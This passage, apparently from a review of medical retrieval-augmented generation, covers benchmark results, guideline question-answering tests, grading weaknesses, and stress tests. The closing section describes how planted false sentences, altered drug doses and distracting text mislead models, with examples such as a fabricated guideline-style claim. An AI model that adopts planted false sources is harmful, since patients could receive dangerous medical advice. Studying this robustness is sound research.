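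This is a different danger from being misled by a false passage. Suppose a search about the man with atrial fibrillation returns several passages on kidney function and apixaban but none on itraconazole. Without retrieval, the model's answer might have included a warning about the interaction. With these passages, it may write a well-sourced answer about kidney function that would look correct to the doctor but omits the warning.

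Irrelevant passages also introduced errors. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B included some of this material in its answer.

Accuracy fell more for the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, than for GPT-4o when the cited passage was irrelevant. Llama's statements were true 85.3% of the time when it cited an irrelevant passage and 94.0% when it cited a relevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 95.2% and 97.1%. Llama also took 34.5% of its references from outside the retrieved passages, compared with 11.1% for GPT-4o. The researchers looked up a sample of these outside references and couldn't verify the existence of 77.2% of Llama's and 13.3% of GPT-4o's.

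### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the two main faults by searching with the model's draft answer and filtering out irrelevant passages. They call the combination enhanced RAG, and tested it on 2,374 new questions from five exam-style benchmarks, now retrieving 32 passages. The nine models appear here in order of their accuracy without retrieval:

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional RAG, change in points | Enhanced RAG, change in points |
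|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Enhanced RAG beat conventional RAG with all nine models. Compared with no retrieval, which is the more useful baseline for a developer, conventional RAG made six models worse and enhanced RAG made seven better. The benefit of enhanced RAG mostly shrank as the base model improved, and the two strongest models did best with no retrieval.

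GPT-5.4 scored 2.6 points lower with conventional RAG (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.9), a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. With enhanced RAG it scored 1.0 point lower, which is compatible with no effect.

A strong model has fewer errors left to correct, which explains some of the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B got 46.1% of questions wrong from memory, and enhanced RAG removed about 14% of those errors. GPT-4o got 24.3% wrong, and enhanced RAG removed about 2% of those errors. So GPT-4o benefited less even in proportion to its errors. Having fewer errors to correct also can't explain why the strongest models got worse with retrieval.

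The second test used 1,278 Clinical Challenges from the journals of the American Medical Association (JAMA). Each describes a real or realistic patient and asks for the likely diagnosis or the best next step, with four options. The models received the text without the images:

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional RAG | Enhanced RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5% | 64.8% | 69.0% |
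| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 84.4% |

Conventional RAG lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.0 points, or about a third more wrong answers. Enhanced RAG recovered most of the loss, but the model still scored higher without retrieval. GPT-4o lost 2.2 points with conventional RAG and gained 2.0 with enhanced RAG, so for a model of middling strength, the quality of the search determined whether retrieval helped or hurt.

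The third test used 2,019 records of hospital dermatology consultations. The models read each note up to the doctor's assessment and then listed possible diagnoses. With Llama-3.1-8B, the first diagnosis matched a documented one in about 44% of cases without retrieval, 52% with conventional RAG and 55% with enhanced RAG. With Llama-3.1-70B, enhanced RAG raised the figure from about 59% to 64%, while conventional RAG made little difference.

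These are the largest gains in the study, and they were measured on real patients' records. But privacy rules kept those records on the institution's own computers, so the researchers couldn't test GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 on them. The gains might have disappeared with a stronger model, as they did on the other two tests.

Better accuracy also didn't mean fewer dangerous omissions. Two dermatology residents graded Llama-3.1-8B's lists for 40 of the patients without knowing which method had produced them. The lists missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases each with no retrieval, conventional RAG and enhanced RAG. With so few cases, a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

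The repaired search still made many mistakes. Experts examined 27 of the JAMA cases and found that 36.3% of the passages Llama-3.1-8B cited under enhanced RAG were irrelevant. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, but the draft favoured parvovirus B19. This misdirected the search, which found no evidence for the correct diagnosis.

### Why stronger models gain less

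Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what is in public medical texts, and that the benchmarks mostly test this knowledge. Retrieved passages then add little, and irrelevant ones can still cause errors.

If retrieval helps by supplying knowledge that a model lacks, the same model should gain more on questions it can't answer from memory. Llama-3.1-70B's results fit this prediction fairly well. Its worst benchmark was MedXpertQA, a set of very hard questions, where it scored 21.4% from memory and enhanced RAG added 6.8 points. On MMLU, where it already scored 83.6%, it gained 3.4 points, and on MMLU-Pro it lost 2.1. GPT-4's results on MIRAGE also fit, since it lost points on exams but gained 31 points on questions about papers whose text it didn't have. However, the right passages were also unusually easy to find for those questions, so missing knowledge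 may not fully explain the gain.

Another prediction is that removing irrelevant passages should reduce the harm. With a filter, GPT-5.4's loss on the JAMA cases fell from 5.0 points to 1.0. But some of the recovery may come from the model reading fewer passages rather than better ones, because when the filter rejected every passage, the model answered as it would have with no retrieval.

Strong models may have seen the test questions during training, which would inflate their scores without retrieval and make retrieval look less useful than it is on new questions. To check, Kim and colleagues tested whether models could continue a test item from its beginning and fill in a wrong option that had been hidden. Excluding the few items that the models seemed to have memorized made little difference to the results. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though these checks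 could miss questions that a model had learned in different words.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, found that retrieval improved results on all its tasks and that larger models benefited more. In the MIRAGE experiments, the weakest models gained very little. PMC-LLaMA, a small medical model, improved by 0.5 points and Llama 2 by 3.1, while GPT-3.5 improved by 10.9. This is partly because the retrieved text was too long for the two weaker models. The corpus passages averaged 221 tokens, so 32 of them came to about 7,000, but Llama 2 could take in only 4,096 tokens and PMC-LLaMA 2,048.

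A model's strength probably affects its gain from retrieval in two opposite ways. A stronger model is better at using what it retrieves, but it also needs retrieval less. On exam questions the second effect seems larger, because the models can already answer most of them. The first can be larger on tasks that need something the model lacks. In the AgentMD experiment with medical calculators, for example, GPT-4 gained about twice as many points as GPT-3.5. This explanation would reconcile the results of *MRAG* with those of Kim and colleagues, although nobody has tested it by varying model strength and the novelty of the facts in the same experiment.

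Retrieval doesn't always improve a model's answers, even when the corpus covers the exact subject of the questions. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes two matched comparisons. In one, retrieval eliminated hallucinations from a local model's answers about the contrast agents used in medical scans. In the other, retrieval made two commercial models less accurate on questions about antibiotics to prevent endocarditis, a heart infection, and left a third about as accurate as before. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* reports no statistically significant gain from retrieval in tests of ten models on the same subject.

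The same thing happened outside clinical medicine. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* gave GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 a bioinformatics textbook to search, and neither did better overall. Retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on DNA analysis by 29% and raised Claude's by 14%. These models have already learned most of what is in an introductory textbook, so the result roughly fits Kim and colleagues' explanation.

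### The facts that benchmarks leave out

These results are a good argument against giving a strong model 32 passages of public text for every exam question, but a much weaker one against using retrieval in a hospital. Kim and colleagues make this point, noting that benchmarks like theirs rarely involve new guidelines, local protocols or a patient's own record.

Even the dermatology test didn't involve retrieving facts about patients. The model received the consultation note in both conditions, and retrieval searched only the general medical corpus. The test therefore measured whether medical literature helped the model interpret the note, but not whether a system could find the right note in a long record.

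Strong models do improve when given facts they lack. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave seven Gemini models updated guidance, the models gained 15 points on average, far more than any of the nine models in the table above. But the researchers supplied the correct summary, which a real system would have to find.

Kim and colleagues expect that the evidence a strong model still needs will be more specialized than what it has learned, and perhaps harder to retrieve. For example, a hospital's drug protocol may exist in several versions and use local abbreviations absent from the embedding model's training data. The search therefore needs testing on local documents.

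Most studies can't provide that test because they searched only public text, as the review by Yang, Wong and colleagues found. Strong models are most likely to know this kind of text already.

### Uneven methods

The studies also differ widely in what they measure. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of RAG in health care published from January 2024 to May 2026:

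| What researchers evaluated | Studies, out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Quality of the retrieved evidence, separately from the answer | 47 |
| Whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer | 41 |
| Safety, as a formal outcome | 45 |
| Handling of conflicting evidence | 9 |
| Use in a realistic workflow, a prospective study or actual care | 17 |

In the 110 studies that didn't evaluate retrieval separately, a better answer could have come from the retrieved passages, the wording of the prompt or the format of the answer. A worse answer could have come from a bad search or from the model failing to use good search results. Zhao and colleagues warn that in such studies it is easy to credit retrieval with an improvement that something else produced.

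Grading was often weak as well. People graded answers in 94 studies, but only 26 of these reported how well the graders agreed. Another language model did some of the grading in 41 studies, and only 15 of these reported any step to control its biases, such as a preference for certain kinds of answer.

Researchers also define hallucination differently. Some count a statement as a hallucination if the retrieved passages don't support it, and others only if it is false. Suppose GPT-4o correctly adds from memory that itraconazole interacts with apixaban, and none of the passages mentions this. The first definition would count this useful warning as a hallucination. A system could then reduce its hallucination rate by leaving out the kind of facts that went missing in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

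Safety measures vary just as much. Of the 45 studies with a formal safety outcome, 22 mainly used general safety or harm ratings, and 10 mainly assessed clinical consequences, such as recommending a drug the patient shouldn't take or treating an urgent case as routine. Pooled results from these studies would be hard to interpret even if they had all used matched models.

A hospital can get a more useful answer by running its own matched experiment, with its own documents and questions its doctors have asked. Kim and colleagues advise repeating the comparison whenever the base model, retriever, corpus or intended use changes. On the JAMA cases, enhanced RAG raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.0 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.0. A developer who upgraded from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and kept the retrieval would have seen the system's accuracy rise by 9.3 points, and could easily have missed that retrieval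 was now reducing it.

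## Tests on questions from clinical guidelines

On exam-style questions, conventional RAG raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. But Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, gave the same model 13 neurology guidelines to search, and its share of correct answers to questions about them rose from 60% to 87%. In most tests of this kind, researchers put one or more guidelines in the corpus, write questions that the guidelines answer, and have experts grade the model's answers against the text. This setup usually produces large gains, but it also makes the task easier than it would be in a clinic.

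### Early results on hepatitis C

In *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 20 questions they wrote about the European hepatitis C guideline. Putting the guideline in the prompt raised accuracy from 43% to 67%. Accuracy reached 78% when they cleaned the text and converted the tables from images to data files, 90% when they gave the text a consistent structure and turned the tables into lists, and 99% with a custom prompt.

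Lewis and colleagues cite the rise from 43% to 99% as an effect of RAG. But this system didn't split the guideline into passages, and 32 of the 56 percentage points came from reformatting and the prompt.

Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, later tested an actual search with the same guideline and a version of the same model. They asked 15 questions and gave the model the ten closest paragraphs for each. Four of the guideline's authors rated 92% of the answers fully accurate, compared with 37% without retrieval. Four hepatologists who had no role in the guideline rated 93% fully accurate with retrieval and 50% without it.

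### Neurology, stroke and oral cancer

Masanneck and colleagues chose five topics from each of 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines. For each topic they wrote one question about the recommendation itself and one about an invented patient, which gave 130 questions. They asked each model every question four times. Two doctors who didn't know which model had answered graded each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong, and a third settled disagreements. When GPT-4o was given the guidelines, its wrong answers fell from 60 to 19 out of 520, and the number of questions whose grades varied between repeats fell from 33 to 15.

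In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (2025), Vach, Gliem and colleagues used two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck, and wrote 85 questions in German. GPT-4o-mini answered 20% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 58% when given the five closest guideline passages, while its wrong answers fell from 33% to 15%. Three larger models, tested only with retrieval, answered between 57% and 71% correctly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, but the differences among the four models with retrieval were not statistically significant.

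The most carefully controlled of these studies is by Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions about Germany's 156-page guideline on oral cancer and tested five models with and without a search of it. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the five, graded accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged answers that contained a hallucination:

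| Model | Accuracy, without → with retrieval | Answers with a hallucination, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% |

As on exam questions, the weaker models gained most. The accuracy gains of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, though these models had less room to improve on a 5-point scale. Hallucinations fell sharply in all five models. Retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, which left fewer opportunities for false claims, but the fall in hallucinations remained after Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length.

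Other guideline systems have done less well. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* describes LiVersa, a RAG system for liver disease. Hepatologists judged its answers more accurate than those of some general-purpose models, but less comprehensive and less safe. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review, found only one RAG system among studies on dementia, and it improved usability but not accuracy.

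### Why the gains are larger than on exams

A guideline test makes the search much easier. Vollmer and colleagues searched a single guideline that they knew contained the answers, so the search couldn't return another country's advice or an older edition. It put the right section among its top five results 92% of the time. Kim and colleagues searched a large general corpus, and their search returned nothing relevant for 31% of questions.

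The models also start from a lower score, because they contain less information about a particular German guideline than about the medicine in US licensing exams. Some questions are hard even for a specialist to answer from memory. In the oral cancer test, 17 of the 50 questions asked for details such as the strength of a recommendation or the grade of its evidence, which a surgeon doesn't need to remember to treat a patient well.

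The test may not specify which guideline the graders are using. Vollmer and colleagues' standard prompt instructed the models to follow current medical guidelines but did not name the German one. Unless the question named it, a model could lose marks for giving sound advice based on American guidelines. Retrieval removes this ambiguity, which would be useful in a German hospital. But some of the gain then comes from the researchers having already chosen the right document.

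Retrieval probably also helps more when questions follow the guideline's text closely. Vollmer and colleagues later added 25 questions selected from the guideline's recommendations. Retrieval raised accuracy by 1.11 points on these, compared with 0.64 on the original 50. GPT-5's gain roughly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.64, and became statistically significant. Even a strong model can therefore benefit when the answer is a specific line in a document it hasn't memorized.

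Masanneck and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that searched the web, and it answered 67% of the neurology questions correctly. This score can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 87% because the base models differ. But the web contains outdated and conflicting advice that the document collection left out. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the collection to the tested guidelines may have favoured GPT-4o.

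### Choosing the guideline, and questions without an answer

Doctors don't usually tell the system which guideline contains the answer. The NICE system built by Lewis and colleagues works in conditions closer to these, because it has to find the right passage among 300 guidelines. Seven British clinicians graded its answers to 70 questions and scored them 98.7% for accuracy with GPT-4.1 and 96.6% with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. So a system can search a large corpus and still give good results when the question is clear.

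However, each of the 70 questions needed only one guideline, a limitation that Lewis and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the man with atrial fibrillation needs surgery for oral cancer. The cancer guideline covers the operation, but the advice on when to stop his apixaban beforehand is in different guidance and depends on his kidney function. A system could retrieve an excellent passage on the surgery and never search for the advice on apixaban.

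They also didn't properly test whether the system declines to answer when no guideline applies, although their prompt tells it to. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) lets its model select up to six sections for a question that spans several guidelines, and similarly instructs it to say if they don't contain the answer rather than use general knowledge. To find out whether such instructions work, researchers need to include questions that the corpus can't answer. They should also count refusals when the answer is present, because otherwise a system that refused every question would look safe.

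Some patients fit no recommendation, because guideline panels rely on trials that exclude many people. The main apixaban trial, for example, excluded patients with very poor kidney function. A model may apply the closest recommendation to such a patient and cite it correctly, although it was written for different patients. Tests rarely include these cases, probably because researchers usually start from a recommendation and write a question that it answers. Graders would also have no recommendation to mark the answer against.

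Expert consensus could replace the missing guideline text. For 25 invented hepatitis C patients, Giuffrè and colleagues had four hepatologists decide independently which drugs were suitable, and took the majority view. For one common drug combination, the hepatologists had no majority in 5 of the 25 cases and needed a further review. Experts would probably disagree more about patients outside the guidelines, so a test of such patients would need to accept more than one answer.

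### Finding a recommendation and applying it

In the neurology study, GPT-4o with the guidelines answered 92% of the knowledge questions correctly and 82% of the questions about patients. The web-search system had a similar gap (72% against 63%), but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most models without retrieval had smaller gaps.

Masanneck and colleagues suggest that the search is less precise when a question tells a patient's story, because the story shares less of its wording with the guideline. Another possibility is that the models found the right recommendations but failed to apply them. The study's scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

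The early hepatitis C study is more informative here because it had no search step that could fail. With the unedited guideline in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 86% of questions about the main text but only 52% of those about patients. The reformatted guideline and custom prompt eventually raised both to 100%. This suggests that better documents and instructions can fix many failures to apply a recommendation, although the study had only five questions about patients.

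Vach and colleagues examined the 50 wrong answers that their four models gave with retrieval:

| Cause | Wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 40 | Confusing surgery on the carotid artery with inserting a stent |
| Reasoning | 8 | Misreading the age limits for an operation to relieve pressure on the brain |
| Wording of the question | 2 | Asking when two antiplatelet drugs are advisable, without naming the condition |

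On this evidence, improving the search would help most. But the researchers didn't classify the 78 answers graded as inaccurate, which included incomplete ones. These could easily include answers where the model found the right recommendation but left out one of its conditions.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.08 out of 5 for accuracy from memory and 4.44 with the search. When Vollmer and colleagues instead gave it the correct section for each question, it scored 4.96, with no hallucinations. The search therefore achieved about 40% of the gain from supplying the correct section. It usually found the right section, so missing sections probably don't explain all of the shortfall. The other passages it returned may have distracted the model.

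A model can retrieve the right passage and still make a mistake that a doctor would find odd. In *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models* (2025), Tung, Le and colleagues tested a system that advises on the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test for prostate cancer. One invented patient, aged 55, had a PSA of 2.8 ng/mL. The system retrieved a European passage that gave the usual threshold as 3.0 and recommended considering a repeat test for a "moderately elevated" PSA of up to 10. The system called 2.8 moderately elevated and recommended an unnecessary test.

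The passage never states that "moderately elevated" means between 3 and 10. A doctor would infer this from the threshold, but the model didn't, and it made the same mistake in all five runs. Tung and colleagues suggest defining such terms in the text, so a guideline written for doctors may need editing before a model can use it reliably.

In *CARE-RAG*, Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about their trauma. They asked models 33 questions under three conditions: with the right passages, with the right passages mixed with distracting ones, and with only wrong passages. Most models answered every multiple-choice question correctly but did worse on yes-or-no questions, where GPT-4o got 70% right and Claude Opus 4.1 got 80%.

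Many models answered that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. The therapist typically doesn't comment on specifics, but may mention how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible. The two clinicians who reviewed the answers called this a grey area and thought a model could fail the question yet still give suitable feedback in practice.

Potluri and colleagues report that the models still made errors when given the right passages, but their main table doesn't separate scores for the three conditions, so it doesn't show how often this happened. If the perfect multiple-choice scores include the condition with wrong passages, the models must have answered those questions without relying on the retrieved text. The PSA case is clearer evidence, because Tung and colleagues checked what the system had retrieved and how it reasoned.

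*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tests separately, and on a much larger scale, whether models detect a recommendation and whether they follow it. It tests eight models on simulated conversations built from 32,155 recommendations. A language model grades the responses, which makes a test of this size affordable.

Failures to apply a recommendation can be dangerous even when they are rare. When GPT-4o answered with the neurology guidelines, 4% of its answers were graded wrong, a category that included dangerous advice as well as incorrect or badly incomplete answers. In one example, a system retrieved the right guideline but didn't mention that the recommended treatment was off-label, meaning that regulators hadn't approved it for that use. On the NICE questions, each clinician marked an average of 1 answer in 70 as unsafe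 with GPT-4.1 and 3 in 70 with o4-mini, mainly because details were missing, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. A doctor who checks only the sentences in the answer won't find these omissions.

### Comparison with junior clinicians

Tung and colleagues compared their PSA system with five junior clinicians in Singapore: three urology residents, a family medicine resident and a first-year medical officer. Each gave a recommendation for 44 invented patients, first from memory and then with any reference material they liked. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with either the European or the American urology guideline:

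| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Clinicians from memory | 62.3% |
| Clinicians with reference material | 74.1% |
| RAG system | 95.5% |

The clinicians ordered unnecessary tests and missed tests that patients needed. When a patient had a raised PSA, for example, they often waited too long before the next step. When the two guidelines disagreed about how often to test, the system reported both recommendations, while the clinicians generally followed one.

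The clinicians with reference material took an average of 28 seconds per patient, only 5 seconds longer than clinicians working from memory. The European guideline has 239 pages, so they can't have read much of it. The result suggests that the system does better than clinicians who look at a guideline quickly, but doesn't show that it would do better than clinicians who read one carefully.

The system also used software, rather than the language model, to first estimate each man's life expectancy from his age and illnesses. The software stopped the process if he was unlikely to live another 10 years or was over 72. These rules probably account for some of the system's advantage on patients who shouldn't have a test. They also caused one of its two errors, by ruling out a 72-year-old with strong risk factors for prostate cancer.

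The system's 95.5% accuracy comes from running the same 44 cases five times. It failed the same two cases in every run, so it got 42 of 44 patients right. The repeats show that the system is consistent but add no new evidence of its accuracy. Tung and colleagues didn't test the base model without retrieval, so their study can't show how much the guidelines helped.

Junior clinicians are a reasonable comparison for a tool that would mainly help non-specialists, but experts are a higher standard. According to *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology*, AI was still less accurate and less safe than experts in common scenarios about treating high blood pressure.

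### Problems with the grading

In most of these tests, a few people wrote the questions and graded the answers, and sometimes the same person did both. One of the two graders in the German stroke study had helped write the questions. Giuffrè and colleagues kept these roles separate, but they chose the system's settings by testing them on the 15 questions whose answers the experts later graded. This probably made the results look better than they would on new questions.

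The results also depended on who graded the answers. When the system retrieved only one paragraph, the guideline's authors rated 82% of its answers accurate, 45 percentage points more than without retrieval. The independent hepatologists rated 60% of the same answers accurate, a gain of only 10 points that was not statistically significant. With ten paragraphs, both panels found a large gain.

Graders who aren't told which model wrote an answer may still be able to tell whether it used retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations from the answers and asked three surgeons to guess which ones had used the guideline, and the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time. An expert who expects retrieval to help could therefore unintentionally favour the answers that used it. The graders in the neurology study, the German stroke study and the later hepatitis C study weren't told which system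 had answered, but they may also have been able to guess.

The surgeons' standards also changed between rounds. In the first round, they found hallucinations in 7.3% of answers from a GPT-5 system with the guideline and 1.3% of Mistral's answers without it. The later matched test showed the opposite pattern, with Claude finding hallucinations in 4% of GPT-5's answers with the guideline and 36% of Mistral's without it. In their second round of grading, the surgeons found hallucinations in 16.5% of all answers, close to Claude's 18.2%. The direction of the improvement is credible because it appeared in all five models, but the exact hallucination rates depend heavily on how strict the grader is.

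Vollmer and colleagues therefore rely most on measures that need no judgement, such as how often the search found the right section, but these can't show that the final answer was right.

Automated scores can also measure the wrong thing. In the NICE study, retrieval raised o4-mini's "faithfulness" from 34.8% to 99.5%. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the guideline text supports, so the roughly two thirds of claims that were unsupported without retrieval weren't necessarily false. The measure also ignores omissions, which caused most of the unsafe answers. The grading model, GPT-4.1-Mini, made mistakes too, such as marking down a correct answer about thyroid tests because it misread the guideline's indentation.

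The clinicians' grades avoid these faults, but they cover only answers written with retrieval. Lewis and colleagues report a 67% reduction in unsafe responses between GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which readers could easily mistake for the effect of retrieval, although both models used the same search. To measure that effect, the seven clinicians would also have had to grade answers that the same models wrote to the same 70 questions without access to the guidelines.

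## Tests with irrelevant, conflicting, outdated or falsified sources

In most guideline tests, the corpus contained the right answer, but a hospital's search will sometimes return an unrelated passage, an old edition, a retracted paper or an incorrect page. Several research groups have deliberately given models such material and measured how much worse their answers became. These stress tests use far more bad material than a doctor would normally see, so their error rates aren't estimates of everyday risk.

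### When it pays to trust a source

A model that always follows its sources repeats their errors, and one that always trusts its memory ignores new evidence. The better policy depends on how accurate each is. Suppose a retrieved page is right for 90% of questions, the model always adopts the page's answer, and errors in the page are unrelated to errors in memory. For 1,000 questions:

| Right from memory | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in right answers |
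|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (common facts) | 45 | 95 | −50 |
| 60% (drug doses) | 360 | 60 | +300 |
| 5% (a drug approved after training) | 855 | 5 | +850 |

In the second row, for example, following the page corrects 360 (90%) of the model's 400 wrong answers and spoils 60 (10%) of its 600 right ones. Following the page helps whenever the page is more accurate than the model's memory. If the pages were right only half the time, the model in the second row would get 100 fewer questions right by following them than by relying on memory.

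A model that could always tell which of the two was right would do better than either policy. In the second row, it would fail only when both were wrong, so it would get 96% right.

### Irrelevant text

Distraction is easy to test with exam questions, because researchers can add a sentence without changing the right answer. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added such sentences to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one question, a boy with painful urination jokes that a mystery novel has a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. The joke led GPT-4o to choose a virus with single-stranded DNA. The added sentences lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%, with average losses of about 4% for commercial models and 11% for open general-purpose models.

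*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by writing each distracting sentence to suggest a particular wrong option and keeping the most misleading candidate. The scores of nine open models fell by 19 to 32 percentage points. In one case, a remark about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers led Llama-3.1-8B to choose "teardrop cells". The model dismissed the parrot as a red herring in its written reasoning but still used it as a clue. Telling three of the models to ignore irrelevant information didn't help.

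Their remedy uses software that blocks each sentence in turn to find the one the answer depends on most. If the model's internal representation of that sentence doesn't fit the rest of the case, the model answers without it. This recovered 17 to 23 points and lost about 2 points on ordinary questions. The method requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind GPT, Gemini and Claude don't offer. It would also probably miss a passage that is on topic but wrong, since such a passage fits the case.

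These sentences were part of the patient's story, whereas a search adds whole passages. Vishwanath and colleagues also gave models excerpts from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, and accuracy changed by −10.3% to +1.9%. This result is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found with the irrelevant passages that ordinary searches return.

### A source that contradicts the model's memory

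*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) paired each of 1,294 questions with a page containing the answer, then altered that answer. For 249 questions about drug doses, taken from UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, it multiplied the doses by factors from 0.1 to 10. Across all subjects, when a model's answer was correct without the page and the page was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the page's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the model's own answer was wrong and the page was right, both followed the page 90% of the time.

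The models were less likely to accept an altered answer the further it was from their own. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept that answer when the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, and switched to the page's answer when that was 30 or 45 mg. It therefore rejected a dose ten times the reference answer but accepted one 50% above it, an error that a doctor would also be less likely to notice.

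Models also followed the page more often when they were less sure of their own answer. Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the page and keeps the answer that ranks higher. The correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model wrongly rejected correct pages about four times as often. The correction helps in a test with many false pages, but it could lower accuracy in a hospital whose documents are nearly always right.

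Earlier studies outside medicine reached opposite conclusions about whether models rely more on memory or on sources. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to the quality of the false text. In a 2021 study that only swapped names in a passage, models kept their own answer 47% of the time, but in a later study that used fluently written counter-evidence, models followed the text 96% of the time.

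False statements still mislead newer models. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false sentence supporting a wrong option to each of 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. With the false sentences added, GPT-5.4 missed 36% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 40%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 65%, although Gemini had the highest score without them. Longer reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly more resistant and Gemini less resistant.

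The wording of the false sentence mattered a great deal:

| Apparent origin of the false claim | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| A guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure | 69.5% |
| A plain statement with no source | 65.2% |
| The patient's own belief | 18.5% |

Invented exceptions and thresholds did more damage than irrelevant details. Clinicians and clinical researchers reviewed 89 responses, most of them wrong, and judged that 34 could cause serious harm.

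It isn't obvious that a model should resist all such sentences. A claim that looks like a hospital procedure might be one, and a model can't determine this from the sentence alone. The reviewers also judged that the original answer was still correct in only 84% of the items they checked. Zhou and colleagues count it as a failure when a model drops a remembered answer because an official-looking text contradicts it, but a doctor who wants a system to apply a guideline issued last month needs it to do exactly that. The surrounding software has to give the model some evidence of where the text came from.

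### Sources that disagree with each other

A search often returns several passages, which may include both true and false ones. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models a true sentence for the right option and false ones for all the others, average accuracy returned to 70.5%. GPT-5.4 lost only 4% of its right answers, while one weaker model lost 52%.

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, used longer and more natural material. They paired yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss, with 920 pairs of documents that took opposite sides:

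| Documents provided | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 77.9% |
| The correct one | 97.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| The incorrect one | 64.5% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| Both, correct one first | 94.5% | 83.3% | 59.6% |
| Both, incorrect one first | 81.1% | 78.8% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o did better when given the correct and incorrect documents together than when given neither, but its score depended heavily on which came first. A retriever can therefore do harm by ranking an incorrect document above the correct one. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the correct document than with none, perhaps because the documents averaged 2,347 words. The models were prompted to answer from the documents, so some of their errors with incorrect documents came from following instructions.

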